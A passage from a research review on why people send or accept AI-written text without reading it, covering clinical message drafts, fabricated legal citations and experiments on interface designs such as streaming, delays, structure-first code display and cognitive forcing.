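In the group that received drafts first, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. One draft in the paper has 103 words, which would take an average reader 26 seconds, so five seconds would cover only the first 20 words. Doctors may have judged drafts by their openings, or read a few fully and ignored the rest. They may also have read some drafts after clicking "Start with Draft", which the software counted as writing time.

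The San Diego system also added a line to messages by default saying that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the automatically generated text. In one example, the line was in the draft before the doctor had touched it. Patients therefore can't treat the line as evidence that anyone read the message.

Other studies disagree about whether drafts save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and finds low use, a nearly universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing drafts may take doctors longer than writing replies themselves, but the researchers inferred this from comparing AI-generated replies with real ones. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a randomised trial with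 17 eye doctors in Kyoto, drafts cut the time for a discharge summary by an estimated 59 seconds but made referrals take longer. The range for summaries was from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost.

Doctors' low use of AI drafts limits how much unread text reaches patients. It could also mean that busy doctors spend time reading drafts they then reject. In that case, it would make more sense to stop generating drafts for messages that need no answer than to urge doctors to read more.

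### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who file unchecked text may have to explain themselves to a judge. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), an employment case before the California Court of Appeal, the plaintiff's lawyer had used AI tools to draft his briefs. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases existed but did not contain the quoted words. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on the rules for summary judgment, a way of deciding a case without a trial, but that decision never mentions summary judgment.

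The court found that the lawyer missed the fabrications because "he did not read the cases the AI tools cited". It published the ruling to warn lawyers that they must personally read and verify every citation before filing it. It also fined him $10,000, according to the Daily Journal. The newspaper reports that he wrote the first drafts himself, had ChatGPT improve them and ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the final version before he filed it.

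Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin thinks the total is small, all things considered, and attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

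If he is right, the decline doesn't show that people are checking more. A lawyer who never looks up a citation will file fewer invented ones when the model invents fewer. The recent counts may also rise, because Charlotin probably added many of the pre-2026 cases after 2025 ended. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated only 712 in late December 2025.

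Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves, so the total isn't a count of careless lawyers either. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that no court noticed. Turning the total into a rate would also require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI.

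### What a filing can prove

An invented quotation in a brief shows that nobody checked it against the source or that nobody acted on the check. The lawyer could still have read every page carefully, found the argument convincing and never opened the cases, because an invented citation looks like a real one. In *Noland*, the quotations showed that the lawyer hadn't read the cases, but not that he had failed to read his own brief.

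Even if a filing cites an invented case, a person may have drafted it. A British prosecutor, for example, cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in an argument she may have written entirely herself. A Guardian report from November 2026, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), traced the citation to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

Signs of editing don't prove that someone checked the text. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which one side told the court that the other's brief contained fabricated quotations. The next day, the lawyer responsible filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he was not new to the technology, but he had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.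 When several people share a draft, each may assume that someone else has read it closely.

The document's history would provide better evidence. A sentence left over from the chatbot, such as an offer to make the brief shorter, would suggest that nobody had read that page. A log showing that the lawyer filed a 30-page brief two minutes after generating it would be even stronger evidence. A filing with no errors doesn't show that anyone read it, because the model may have got everything right.

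### Remembering one's own essay

People might also hand in an essay without taking in what it argues. In the best-known study of this, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people writing essays with and without AI. According to *PAUSE* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

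The study is a preprint with a small sample, and its evidence for lasting effects is weaker than the headline number suggests. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants remained for the last session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and seemed less engaged. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in a comment on the study that its results could be interpreted more conservatively.

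Poor recall is also weak evidence that people didn't read. People who write their own essays choose the words and may spend a minute on a sentence that takes five seconds to read, so they would probably remember more than ChatGPT users even if the ChatGPT users had read every line. A fairer comparison would give another group a finished essay to read for a fixed time and then test their recall. If ChatGPT users remembered less than these readers, they had probably skimmed. The recognition test that Mei and colleagues gave people on their own drafts comes closer to measuring how much they took in, but it had no comparison group either.

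Brain connectivity is even weaker evidence about reading. Writing from scratch and revising a draft are different activities, so the two groups' brain signals might well differ even if both worked equally hard.

### Procedural collapse

*Procedural Collapse* (Kim and Mei, 2026) argues that users leave drafts unread in large part because of how chatbots deliver text. People often attribute unread drafts to laziness or overreliance on AI instead.

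Their argument starts with how people write without help. A writer plans, drafts a paragraph, notices that it doesn't fit and revises, attending to each stage in turn because she can't keep the structure, argument, evidence and wording in mind together. A chatbot replaces these stages with one finished draft, which she still has to check at every level. It may need more checking than her own draft would, since the draft may not fit her purpose or may include claims she never considered.

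Kim and Mei argue that checking everything in a draft at once overloads a writer's working memory. She keeps checking, but her attention narrows to whatever is easiest to judge, which is whether the draft looks complete, and she skims the argument she meant to examine. They distinguish this procedural collapse from cognitive offloading, in which a person decides that thinking isn't worth the effort. They predict that engagement will fall as the demands on working memory rise, however motivated the writer is.

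Some of the eye surgeons' comments fit this account. One called the drafts "a maze of information" and said it wasn't trivial to read eight lines and decide what to add, where to add it and what to delete. Reading and editing a ten-page report should be far harder.

But a writer can check a finished draft in stages rather than all at once, reading it first for the argument, again for the facts and a third time for the style, as editors do with other people's manuscripts. Kim and Mei would need to explain why chatbot users don't do this. The most likely reasons are that it takes too long or that the draft seems good enough, and these are again explanations based on effort and trust.

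The theory also explains invented citations poorly. Looking up quotations is tedious but puts little strain on working memory, since the lawyer can search for them one by one. Kim and Mei's paper is a short theoretical argument without an experiment. It is about students, for whom working out the argument is much of the purpose of writing, whereas a doctor confirming an appointment loses little by letting a model choose the words.

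### Haste, habit and misplaced trust

Experiments on deadlines offer some evidence that people use text they haven't read because they are in a hurry, but haste can't be the whole explanation. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, few of the people who had a chatbot throughout pasted any of its text, even with only ten minutes to write an essay.

The evidence that people use or send unread text out of habit is mostly indirect. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) raises the possibility that students who routinely delegate their thinking may get worse at doing it alone, and so delegate more. Neither seniority nor experience with AI made the students more reflective users, which counts against the hope that people will learn to check with practice.

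More direct evidence links trust to less checking. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted AI more said they checked less (a correlation of −0.31). Yet 64% of the 56 users had found an error that could have affected a patient's care. The figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how much they check. Checking less could also lead to more trust, because people who rarely check will find few errors.

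In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when corrections took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. The lawyer in *Noland* told the court that he hadn't known AI could fabricate legal authority, according to a summary by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors. He had an incentive to say this, but he also used more AI tools to check the brief, which is consistent with misplaced trust.

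These explanations can all be true of the same person. They differ in what should make her check more:

| Explanation | What should increase checking |
|---|---|
| Haste | More time with the same draft |
| Habit | A break in the routine, such as an unfamiliar program |
| Misplaced trust | Accurate information about how often the model is wrong |
| Procedural collapse | The same text in stages, with no extra time or reward |

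An experiment could vary these conditions and plant errors at several levels, such as a wrong date, a claim that doesn't follow from the evidence and two paragraphs that contradict each other. It would have to keep the total time the same, because people who receive text in stages also have more chances to look at it. If people who received the whole draft caught the date but missed the contradiction, and people who received it in stages caught both, that would be good evidence for Kim and Mei's account.

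A bonus for accuracy would test their boldest claim, that procedural collapse is the main cause. If it is, paying people more should do little to improve their accuracy on a long draft. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a higher reward reduced overreliance, but a maze has only one level to check. Eye tracking could separate people who read a contradiction without noticing it from people who never reached the second paragraph, which error counts can't do.

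### When the recipient has to do the reading

People who send text they haven't read take up the recipient's time and expose them to errors. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania went through one motion and found eight authorities that were irrelevant, misquoted or didn't support the lawyers' claims. The opposing side had flagged one false quotation. Judges have complained that such work distracts them from the merits of their cases, Bloomberg Government reported.

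Courts can make lawyers pay some of the expenses that their errors cause others. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a case in which a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay the other side up to $10,000 in legal costs after he cited fictitious cases in three filings. In Kuhle's model, such orders raise *D*, the damage that an error does to the person deciding whether to check.

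But recipients may have to find the errors to recover their legal costs. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers did not detect the fabrications, and the court refused to award them fees. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) concludes that lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations may lose the chance to recover costs. This gives lawyers a reason to check every citation they receive, even those their opponents have already checked.

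Editing a draft can save time overall even when the resulting message is longer. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, this took the surgeon 24 seconds less than writing an answer, and the result was about 40 words longer. A patient would need about ten more seconds to read it, and may appreciate the more complete answer.

When one person writes to many, sending unread text can take readers more time than it saves the writer. If the club secretary posts the 400-word announcement instead of three lines of her own, each member who reads it all spends about a minute and a half longer. If all 60 members do, that adds up to an hour and a half, while she saves perhaps ten minutes of reading and cutting. Members who suspect that a chatbot wrote it may stop reading before they reach the meeting time. Those who reach it can't easily check it, because the coach company's email is in the secretary's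 inbox.

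## Which ways of presenting output change how closely it is read?

The secretary's chatbot could have displayed the announcement more slowly, put the meeting time first, or marked the details she never supplied. Researchers have tested changes like these, but they have mostly measured votes, ratings or errors caught rather than how closely people read. Even a change that makes people read more closely may not help them, because the extra reading leaves less time for the task.

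### Showing an answer as the model writes it

Chatbots normally stream their answers, so the words appear as the model produces them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied how this affects people's judgement of the text. Their data came from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and can vote for the better answer.

In March 2026, the site began storing answers to repeated questions to save money. If a model had recently answered the same opening question, the server chose at random whether to stream a new answer from the model or replay a stored one. The developers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, but a fault cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

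Among 1,005 votes that picked a winner, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points compared with a new answer to the same question. Visitors were randomly assigned to get a replay, so differences between visitors are unlikely to explain the gap.

New and stored answers can differ in wording, so the researchers also compared votes on the same 265 stored texts when they were streamed and when they were shown all at once. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once. Voters who saw a text all at once were 12 percentage points more likely to call it superficial, 7 points more likely to call it incorrect and 23 points less likely to call it complete.

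This second comparison is not fully random, because the first person to ask a question could only get a new answer. But the difference was about the same (28 points) among the 44 texts for which the random draw decided every appearance, so the way the text appeared clearly affected the votes.

One explanation is that people read streamed text more closely. They may find it easier to follow text as it appears, and may be more likely to skim an answer shown all at once, which could easily make it seem superficial. But voters may also have given the streamed answer credit for visible effort. Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which people valued the same results from a travel website more if they had watched the site search for them.

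The random draw can't separate these explanations, because both predict fewer votes for the replay. A replay changed how fast the text appeared, whether visitors saw it being written and how long they had to follow it, all at once. The site recorded votes and reactions, but not gaze or reading time.

The penalty was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500, or roughly 250 words. This is weak evidence for the reading explanation, since a very short answer leaves little to skim. However, a long answer also shows more effort, and a test for a steady increase in the penalty with length was not significant.

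Chen and colleagues suggest telling half of the readers that software sets the pace of the text and that the pace doesn't depend on how much work the model did. If this weakened the preference for streaming, people were probably rewarding effort; otherwise, the preference probably came from how they read. Tracking readers' eyes would be a more direct test.

Streaming can only help people read if they read the text as it appears. Su and colleagues interviewed the programmers in their eye-tracking study and found that 60% usually waited for AI-generated code to finish before reading it. Some said the code appeared too fast to follow. Displaying it at a readable pace would avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated text slightly higher when it appeared a little faster than average reading speed.

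### Making people wait

While waiting for a slow answer, people can think about their question, reread their notes, or leave. Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were streamed. Slow answers are often long answers to hard questions, so the researchers compared each answer's time with the typical time for its model and length. They also used days when a provider's computers were busy, which slowed answers for reasons unrelated to the question.

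The average chance of a follow-up question was 23%, and each doubling of the wait lowered it by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from very long waits. Visitors whose median wait was 111 seconds were 3.6 percentage points less likely to ask again than those with the fastest answers, but waits of up to about 40 seconds made little difference. Slower answers did not receive significantly more or fewer votes.

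The researchers found a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT. Across 4.4 million replies, people were less likely to send another message after a slower reply. Doubling a typical six-second wait would lower the chance of another message by about one percentage point, from an average of 39%. When the researchers used only delays caused by busy computers, the effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models but not for GPT-4 and later models.

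Someone who doesn't ask a follow-up question hasn't necessarily read less. They may have found what they needed or gone back to work, which could be the best use of their time.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of delay by having 240 Americans use GPT-4o for three short tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and the rest appeared at the same speed for everyone.

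On a seven-point scale, people rated the thoughtfulness of the AI's answers at 5.76 after the shortest wait, 6.09 after the middle one and 6.11 after the longest. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. But the length of the wait had no significant effect on how many prompts they wrote or how often they copied, pasted or started a new chat.

The experiment provides no evidence that waiting made people read more closely. Tan and colleagues did not measure reading, and people can copy a text without reading it. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay and described its effects, only five mentioned using the time for something like rereading the instructions or planning their next question, while 43 took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking.

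A delay that makes an answer seem more carefully considered, without making it any better, could discourage checking by pushing people over the threshold at which, in Kuhle's model, they trust a text unchecked. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the groups, so this is only a possibility.

Participants sent five or six prompts on average, so waiting 20 seconds for each response instead of 2 added about a minute and a half to two minutes to a session of around 25 minutes. They did not report significantly more frustration or effort with the longer delay.

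### Showing the structure of code first

Experienced programmers look for the overall structure of code and skip predictable parts rather than reading straight through. Su and colleagues therefore designed a display that shows the structure first and then fills in the details.

Their algorithm starts by converting the program into a tree. A loop, for example, is one branch, and the instructions inside it are smaller branches. The algorithm then works through the tree, showing an empty outline of each structure before its contents. One of their Java programs contains a loop that goes through the numbers from 2 up to a limit and prints the primes. It appears in this order:

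1. the outline of the loop, `for ()`;
2. the starting value, `int num = 2`;
3. the condition for continuing, `num <= limit`;
4. the change after each round, `num++`;
5. an empty pair of braces, `{}`, for the instructions to repeat;
6. the instructions inside the braces, starting with the outline of the `if` statement that tests whether the number is prime.

Ordinary streaming would show the same characters from left to right, so the closing brace would come last. The new display lets the reader see where the loop ends before learning what it does.

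In one study, 53 programmers viewed three short Java programs. One program appeared all at once, one character by character, and one with its structure first. Participants had up to 34 seconds per program. Eye-tracking data were usable for 44 of the programmers.

People made fewer and longer fixations when code appeared in a moving display, either character by character or structure first, than when the whole program was visible. They also followed the code more closely in order, made shorter jumps between fixations and went back less often. Fixations were longer and more varied with the structure-first display than with the character-by-character one.

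Su and colleagues interpret the longer fixations as sustained focus and possibly deeper processing. But when code appears gradually, people can't look ahead, so they have to read more in order. They may also rest their eyes on one spot while waiting for the next piece. Structure-first display adds whole words and symbols rather than single characters, so it may pause longer between changes, which could explain some of its longer fixations.

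The quiz results give no sign of better understanding. After each program, people answered questions from memory and then another set with the code in front of them. Their average scores were:

| Display | From memory | With the code visible |
|---|---|---|
| Complete from the start | 4.66 | 4.89 |
| Character by character | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| Structure first | 4.36 | 5.00 |

The researchers suggest that the quizzes were too easy to reveal a difference. But each quiz had seven questions, so if each question was worth one point, scores had plenty of room to improve.

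Several participants liked seeing the structure early, and one said that a moving display "forces you to read every part of the code". Such thorough reading may be useful when every line matters, but it takes time. Seven people finished early when the whole program was visible, and nobody did with the moving displays. At the experiment's slowed pace, 1,000 tokens would take three to six minutes to appear, instead of about ten seconds at GPT-5's normal speed. A programmer who needs only one function from a long file would spend most of that time waiting.

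To give people more control, Su and colleagues built a code editor extension that lets users reveal the code all at once or step through it with the arrow keys.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing, a more demanding approach, interrupts people who would otherwise accept an answer immediately, for example by hiding the AI system's answer until they have given their own. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but the designs that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

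Making people answer before they see the advice can also slow them down. In the experiment with sick aliens, it added 14 seconds per alien for people under a timer.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Those people may also be the most likely to skip a long answer.

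The 2021 experiment used short pieces of advice, while Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with longer text from a language model. Their 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Most drafts were over 500 words. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

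Participants first rated whether the plan and draft were ready to use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group clicked to continue. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

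The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, significantly lower than that of the group that answered what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from the control group in the main comparison, so the comparison doesn't show that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. The control group may have been unusually careful, because it also had to rate the work twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback.

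A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. People were also more accurate on the tasks with errors than on those without, the reverse of the raw scores. Both contradictions would disappear if the researchers had accidentally coded accurate feedback as inaccurate in this analysis. In that case, looking for assumptions would have significantly improved accuracy after all. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

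Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups, so the questions didn't make the work feel much harder. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but the group that answered them had the highest rate of overreliance. People's preferences may therefore be a poor guide to which questions make them check the AI's output.

Putting in effort before receiving an answer can also make people pay less attention to it. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered the chatbot's clarifying questions spent less time reviewing and evaluating its response, whether or not it contained an error. They used sources about as much as other participants. They may have assumed that the chatbot would follow their requirements because it had asked for them. Clarifying questions can improve a draft, but they seem a poor way to get people to check it.

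### Shorter answers

The simplest way to reduce skimming is to shorten the output. This also leaves the reader more time for the task, but a shorter answer may omit information needed to spot an error.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman and Zhu (2026) had 24 people answer 15 critical-thinking questions with explanations from a language model. The explanations varied in length, and some were wrong. People did well at every length when the explanations were right, but when the explanations were wrong, people answered more accurately with medium-length ones than with short or long ones.

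A short explanation may give people too little to check, while a long one may make a mistake harder to find or look more convincing. The experiment measured whether people answered correctly, so it can't show which of these happened. It was also small. If the researchers divided the questions evenly among three lengths and between right and wrong explanations, each combination had only about 60 answers. The best length probably also depends on the question, so the result is better evidence against always shortening answers than for any particular word count.

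Putting the key point first would let people stop early without missing it. If the most useful information comes sooner, *k* in the stopping formula rises, so people get more from each second. This change is promising because people tend to look mainly at the beginning of long answers. But no experiment published since 2025 seems to have measured how far people read when the key point is moved to the top of an otherwise unchanged answer.

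### Help that nobody asked for

Chatbots often add suggestions and steps that the user didn't ask for. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how these additions relate to the quality of demanding professional work. They gave 34 finance and accounting professionals up to ten hours to estimate the value of a fictional tyre company with GPT-4o's help. Experts graded 101 parts of each report.

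The professionals' prompts averaged 34 words and the replies averaged 404. An average reader would need about an hour and three-quarters to read 60 such replies. The busiest participant had 179 exchanges, and reading that many replies of average length would have taken about five hours, or half of the time available.

The researchers estimated from the transcripts how hard the conversations were to follow. They divided the valuation into small subtasks and checked whether each reply kept to the ones the user had raised. Work tended to get lower grades when replies switched to other subtasks, by about 0.27 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of switching. Straying into loosely related ideas had no clear association with grades once the analysis accounted for switching.

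Disorganised conversations seemed to hurt less experienced professionals more. Among them, each additional standard deviation of estimated burden was associated with a grade about 0.6 points lower. Among more experienced professionals, the association was about a third as large and not statistically significant. Experienced people may find it easier to pick out the useful parts of a cluttered reply.

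The study did not assign people to different kinds of replies, so it can't show that unrequested content caused the lower grades. Someone who doesn't understand a subtask may write confusing prompts, receive scattered replies and do poor work even if the replies do no harm. Confusing prompts did tend to precede more confusing replies. The measure of burden is also an estimate from the text, not a record of what people read or how they felt.

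Participants who used more AI-generated content in a part of the report tended to get higher grades for it, so the results don't mean that people should ignore most of what a chatbot writes. Lepine and colleagues suggest that chatbots should keep to the current subtask and steer the conversation back when it starts to wander. An experiment could test this by giving some people the full replies and others the same replies without the unrequested parts.

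### Highlights and hidden detail

Highlighting can direct attention without removing anything. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which coloured marks showed how confident a model was, what it had left out and which claims were disputed. The marks slowed readers enough to encourage them to review the text critically. People kept skimming if there were too few marks and found them a burden if there were too many.

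In principle, highlights could also help the secretary catch an invented meeting time that she would miss if she skimmed. Software could compare the announcement with her request and mark every date, time and price she hadn't supplied. In You's formula, this would raise *J*, the amount a glance reveals about whether something is worth checking. In the earlier example, quadrupling *J* would raise the highest possible share of worthwhile checks from about 24% to 42%.

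Highlighting may lead people to assume that unmarked text is correct. If the software failed to mark the wrong meeting time, the secretary might be less likely to check it than if there were no highlights. Testing this would require planting errors in both the marked and unmarked parts of a text.

Another approach is to show a summary and let people open the details. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) describes a tool that writes reports on scientific literature and initially shows each section as a title, a short summary and the number of sources. In *LearnMate^2* (2026), students using an AI learning assistant said they valued limited answers that they could expand. Neither the design nor the students' comments show whether people read more closely this way.

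Hiding detail may also lead people to neglect it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the development of an interface that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them. Early testers found layered explanations easier to understand than explanations shown all at once, but they engaged with the warnings less when opening them took more effort. A permanent panel drew attention away from the conversation. The designers kept one compulsory warning, delayed it until people had time to read the message it was about, and made later explanations optional.

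Hiding detail works best when missing it does little harm. The secretary could leave the clothing advice closed, but a note that the meeting time was a guess should be visible from the start. Expandable sections would also help researchers, because someone who never opened a section certainly didn't read it.

### When closer reading isn't worth it

A display that makes people read for longer can still leave them worse off. With *G* = 10, *k* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.5 in the stopping formula, the best reading time is 7 seconds. If a display keeps the reader for 16 seconds, the benefit of reading rises from 5 to 8, but the extra 9 seconds mean 4.5 in lost work, for a net loss of 1.5.

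Holding the reader's attention can still be worthwhile if she underestimates the benefit. Suppose the true *G* is 20, perhaps because an error would also harm other people. Reading for 16 seconds instead of 7 then adds 6 in benefit for the same cost of 4.5. This is the strongest argument for forcing someone to check a doctor's letter or a command that deletes files. It is a poor reason to slow down every reply, because most replies contain nothing worth the extra time.

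Better writing or organisation can help readers get more from a text without reading for longer, as in the earlier example. A researcher who looked only at reading time could wrongly conclude that the rewrite had failed.

Measuring the trade-off requires a primary task and a fixed amount of time for both the task and the reading. The compar:IA visitors and Su and colleagues' programmers had no other work to do. Tan and colleagues gave people tasks but did not grade their answers. Researchers could plant errors in AI replies, give two groups 30 minutes to write a report using either ordinary or highlighted replies, and grade the reports. If the highlights helped people catch more errors but led to worse reports, they would have taken time away from the task. They would be worth using only if those errors mattered more than the work left undone.
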